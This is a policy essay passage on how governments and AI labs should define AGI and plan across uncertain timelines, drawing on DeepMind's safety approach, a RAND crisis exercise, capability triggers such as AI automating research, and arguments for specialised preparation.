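A safety team at an AI company may have good reason to use a demanding definition. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans around "Exceptional AGI", which matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It chose this level because many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge there. The team could still need a separate plan for a narrower system that is dangerous in one field.

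None of these organisations has to wait for anyone to declare that AGI has arrived. If OpenAI announced it tomorrow, the security agency would still need to know what the system could do, and the labour ministry would need to know who was using it.

### RAND's exercises

RAND has seen how much trouble the word "AGI" can cause in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had passed a performance threshold that represented AGI and asked for government support.

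Participants' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

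The exercise doesn't prove that the definitions caused the differences, because participants brought their own, and someone who already favoured rapid action might have preferred a definition that made such action seem urgent. A better test would assign definitions at random, as the survey of AI researchers did with its questions. But the result is a good reason for officials to agree on a definition of AGI before a crisis. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Officials could begin that assessment by asking what the company's system can do and how soon a rival could match it.

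### When to revise a plan

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave two examples of events that should make planners reconsider the assumptions behind late dates. One is AI completing weeks-long software projects without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI has met the software trigger, at least for work that a computer can easily check. Redwood Research reports that AI systems can now often complete massive software tasks of this kind. Its writer expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026 if the tasks needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected only hours or days. On METR's broader set of tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 27 hours at 50% reliability, less than one working week. Sarma and colleagues didn't specify how reliable the AI had to be or how messy the project,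 so someone who wants to keep an old plan can say that the trigger hasn't been met.

AI has probably met the research trigger at Anthropic, but outsiders can't confirm it. Cotra estimated that AI had made research labour there about ten times as productive. That would cut the human work needed for a fixed amount of research by nine-tenths, and even a twofold gain would cut it by half. But the estimate is very uncertain, and a tool that makes people faster at every task may not fully automate any of them. Sarma and colleagues also warned that more automation might only keep progress at its existing pace, though METR's finding that progress has sped up makes this less likely.

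Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of them. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance and then argue about whether AI has crossed it. Avoiding a fixed response is sensible, but it leaves officials free to hold a review and change nothing. A ministry could leave the decision open but commit to reopening its plan within a month of a trigger and publishing the reasons for what it decides.

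Reviews also have to be frequent, because AI's time horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year and an annual review could miss most of the change. A planner who relied on late dates in early 2026 should already have reconsidered the plan, since one trigger has been met on a reasonable reading and the other probably has.

### Preparing for every date

A small group that tries to prepare for every date often won't prepare properly for any of them. Suppose a testing laboratory and a training programme each need ten people before they can do anything useful. A group of ten that puts five people on each will achieve nothing. It should choose one, even if the two projects' calculated values are almost equal.

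Ord argues that people should specialise. One person can prepare thoroughly for AGI in 2028 and another for AGI in 2040, as long as they and their colleagues don't all choose the same date. A large organisation can divide the work internally. Google DeepMind, for example, works on both safety measures that it can apply whenever they are needed and basic research that may take many years.

Specialising requires some coordination, however. In the foundation's example, a hundred researchers who each put the chance of the early date at 42% would all choose safeguards, and nobody would train specialists. They would avoid this if they considered one another's choices, because the hundredth person working on safeguards adds much less than the first. Few people can see what everyone else is doing, but funders and career advisers are better placed to notice a gap and pay someone to fill it.

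Sarma and colleagues also suggest favouring investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Lead time limits this approach too, and they acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the earliest credible forecasts are right. A testing institute that takes four years to build is equally useful for 2035 and 2050 but is no help in 2028. A government that also wants to prepare for AGI in 2028 has to do something smaller immediately, such as lending twenty of its security staff to a team that can test the next model before its release.
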